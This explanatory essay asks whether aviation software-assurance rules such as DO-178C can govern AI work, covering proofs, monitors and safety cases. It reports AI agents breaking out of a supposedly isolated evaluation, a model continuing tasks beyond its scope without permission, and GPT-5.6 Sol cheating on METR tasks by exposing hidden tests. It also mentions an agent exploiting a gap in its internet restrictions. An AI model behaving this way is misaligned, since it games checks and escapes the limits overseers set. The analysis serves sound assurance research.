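Completion rules work best for formal proofs. When an AI system proves that a function meets its contract, a small conventional program can check every step, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. Airbus's unit proof had the same advantage. People still have to read the contract, because if it omits the engine-idle condition, the proof will succeed anyway. If the AI system also writes the contract, it could include an assumption that can never hold, such as an altitude both below 0 and above 10 feet, from which any conclusion follows. DO-333 requires the team to justify every assumption, a rule aimed at this kind of mistake.

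Designs are harder, because the checks on them sometimes pass bad work. How much a pass is worth then depends on how many candidates the designer tried. Suppose a share g of the candidates are good, every good one passes, and the test wrongly passes a share f of the bad ones. The probability that a design which passed is nevertheless bad is

P = f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + g)

A stress simulation for a bracket in the reverser mechanism might wrongly pass one bad design in 10,000. If an engineer whose designs are good half the time submits one and it passes, the chance that it is bad is about one in 10,000. If an AI system instead generates a million designs, only one of them good, and submits any that pass, about 100 bad designs will pass along with the good one, so a design that passed has about a 99% chance of being bad. These numbers are invented, and a capable system would propose far better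 candidates, but passing the simulation is still much weaker evidence when the design was found by searching for whatever the simulation accepts. Coverage worked worse as a target than as a check for the same reason. The remedy is a second test that played no part in the search, such as loading a real bracket until it breaks.

### Proposals to make AI work checkable

Two well-known proposals would make such checks possible for more AI work. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could develop as many services rather than a single general agent with its own goals. Each service would take a request, work with limited time and resources, deliver a result and stop. In the strongest version of this proposal, every service has a requirement, a test and a frozen version, and a wide enough range of services can still do almost anything. People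 can compare the results of competing services before acting on any of them.

One objection is that customers will often prefer an agent that finishes the whole job. Another is that boundaries set on paper may not hold in practice. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. The agents' task was very tightly bounded. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers of highly capable models should not rely on sandboxing alone. Drexler's argument still holds as advice about how to divide up work, but it needs an account of what enforces the boundaries.

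The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others published in 2024, extends proof from programs to an AI system's effects. It has three components: a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. A proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only a sample. Nobody has to understand the AI system's weights if each plan it proposes comes with a proof. The specification can rule out a few disasters without capturing everything people value.

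The proposal depends mainly on having an adequate model of the world. For a chemical reactor, engineers already have equations for temperature and pressure, and a proof that a controller never exceeds a limit would be very useful, though only as reliable as the equations and the sensors. For an agent that handles a company's correspondence, the model would have to predict how people respond to letters, and no one has a model that does this well enough to support a proof. The proposal is therefore strongest in industrial plants with known physics, where IEC 61508 already applies.

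### Agents in an open setting

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) arranges systems by how much of their work AI does. The systems range from vehicles in which AI only interprets sensor data to general language models that operate a computer on someone's behalf. According to the paper, correctness is hard to specify or even to check for these language models.

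An airline that uses an AI agent to order spare parts can write and test a requirement that each order match the mechanic's request. But it also expects the agent not to invent a delivery date, promise a supplier next year's business or use a colleague's password when its own access fails, and nobody would think to write all of that down. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) bases its top-level claim on a system "operating within its defined scope", which assumes that the scope has been defined and that the system will stay inside it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model failed to stay within its scope. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even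 where that might be unsafe.

An agent can also go after the test itself, which the reverser software cannot do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate rests on more than 100 coding tasks, from a few minutes to a day long. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in an interim submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

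| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate does not depend only on the model.

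A clean test result would also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Engineers testing the reverser software do not have to consider whether it passed because it detected the test and changed its behaviour.

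A model's knowledge that it is being tested also undermines the statistical case, because Butler and Finelli's formula assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation it was in. Even if the assumption holds, the formula requires about 30,000 tasks without a harmful act to support a claim of fewer than one per 10,000. If a person needs an hour to review each task, that comes to about 17 years of full-time work, and the count restarts with each new model. OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks.

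METR's position as a verifier is weaker than an aviation authority's. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Checks from outside the model

Since nobody knows exactly how a neural network works, Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted black box and have something else check its outputs as it runs, rather than look for assurance inside the model. They say the goal should be to "Use AI Safely" instead of building safe AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they apply the same approach to the safety frameworks of AI companies, and begin by asking what the system is.

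The best argument for this position is that the old criteria apply in full to a simple monitor, such as the one beside the runway detector. A monitor for the parts-ordering agent could cap the value of an order and block orders from any supplier not on a list. Both rules are easy to specify and test.

The position weakens as the harm becomes harder to specify. A simple rule can't detect a misleading letter to a supplier, so the monitor has to be another AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and ask that such checkers be different in kind from the systems they watch and demonstrably more reliable. For general agents this is very hard to achieve, because measuring reliability requires the standard of correctness that was missing in the first place. Bloomfield and Rushby also expected in 2025 that human-level AI was remote. Many AI researchers would now dispute that forecast, but the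 case for outside checks doesn't depend on it.

### Safety cases before training continues

Several AI companies and researchers have turned to assurance cases instead of checklists. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, and gives initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

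The proposal's strongest point is its timing. DO-178C can leave approval until the end because half-finished reverser software on an office computer can't hurt anyone, but an AI agent can act while it is still in training. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models the week before, after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Approval only at release would have come too late to address that incident.

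OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its later account of its procedures, describes one safety review before a research model is released to employees and another before outsiders can use it. These reviews are stage gates, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI will sometimes hold a model back at one.

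The gates have no published pass mark. OpenAI's staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient, and those judgements "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group. By contrast, a level A applicant who has met 70 of the 71 objectives knows which one is missing, and so does the authority. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary and so a weak source, describes a later proposal for common checks across companies that also did not specify the thresholds or how to pass them.

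*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) criticises AI developers for departing from established safety engineering practice, in which a safety case covers a system in a given context. That context is hard to define for a general model, which goes to millions of users for purposes its developer did not choose, whereas a reactor's safety case concerns one reactor on one site. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step of an assurance argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Inferring that a model is safe to deploy because it passed its developer's tests is not deductive, and Holloway and Graydon found that the steps implied by DO-178C were not either. Aviation can rely on decades of service experience despite its incomplete reasoning, but a model a few weeks old has no such record.

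### When the criteria transfer

The cases above suggest five conditions under which a DO-178C-style rule can govern work by an AI system:

- Someone can write down what counts as correct before seeing the answer. Bun's port met this condition because the old program already existed, and many SWE-bench tasks did not.
- The system cannot see or influence the check, and has not searched through many candidates for one that passes. A proof checker is nearly immune to such a search, but a simulation is not.
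- The verifier is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the system that did the work. A second copy of the same model is a weak choice.
- When a check reveals a gap, someone can find the reason for it. An unexecuted line of code allows this, and an inactive neuron does not.
- Nothing takes effect until the checks are complete, and the approved version is the one that goes into use.

The last condition depends more on how people set up the task than on the AI system. Suppose the reverser team asks an agent to lower the altitude limit from 10 feet to 8. If the agent can only propose a change, the team can handle it like any other, and the old rules apply in full. If the agent can also install software on aircraft, its mistakes can reach the fleet before anyone checks them, and testing the finished code does not cover what else the agent might install. The old rules apply again if the team adds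 a small conventional program that blocks any build an independent reviewer has not signed. That program has only a few requirements, all testable.
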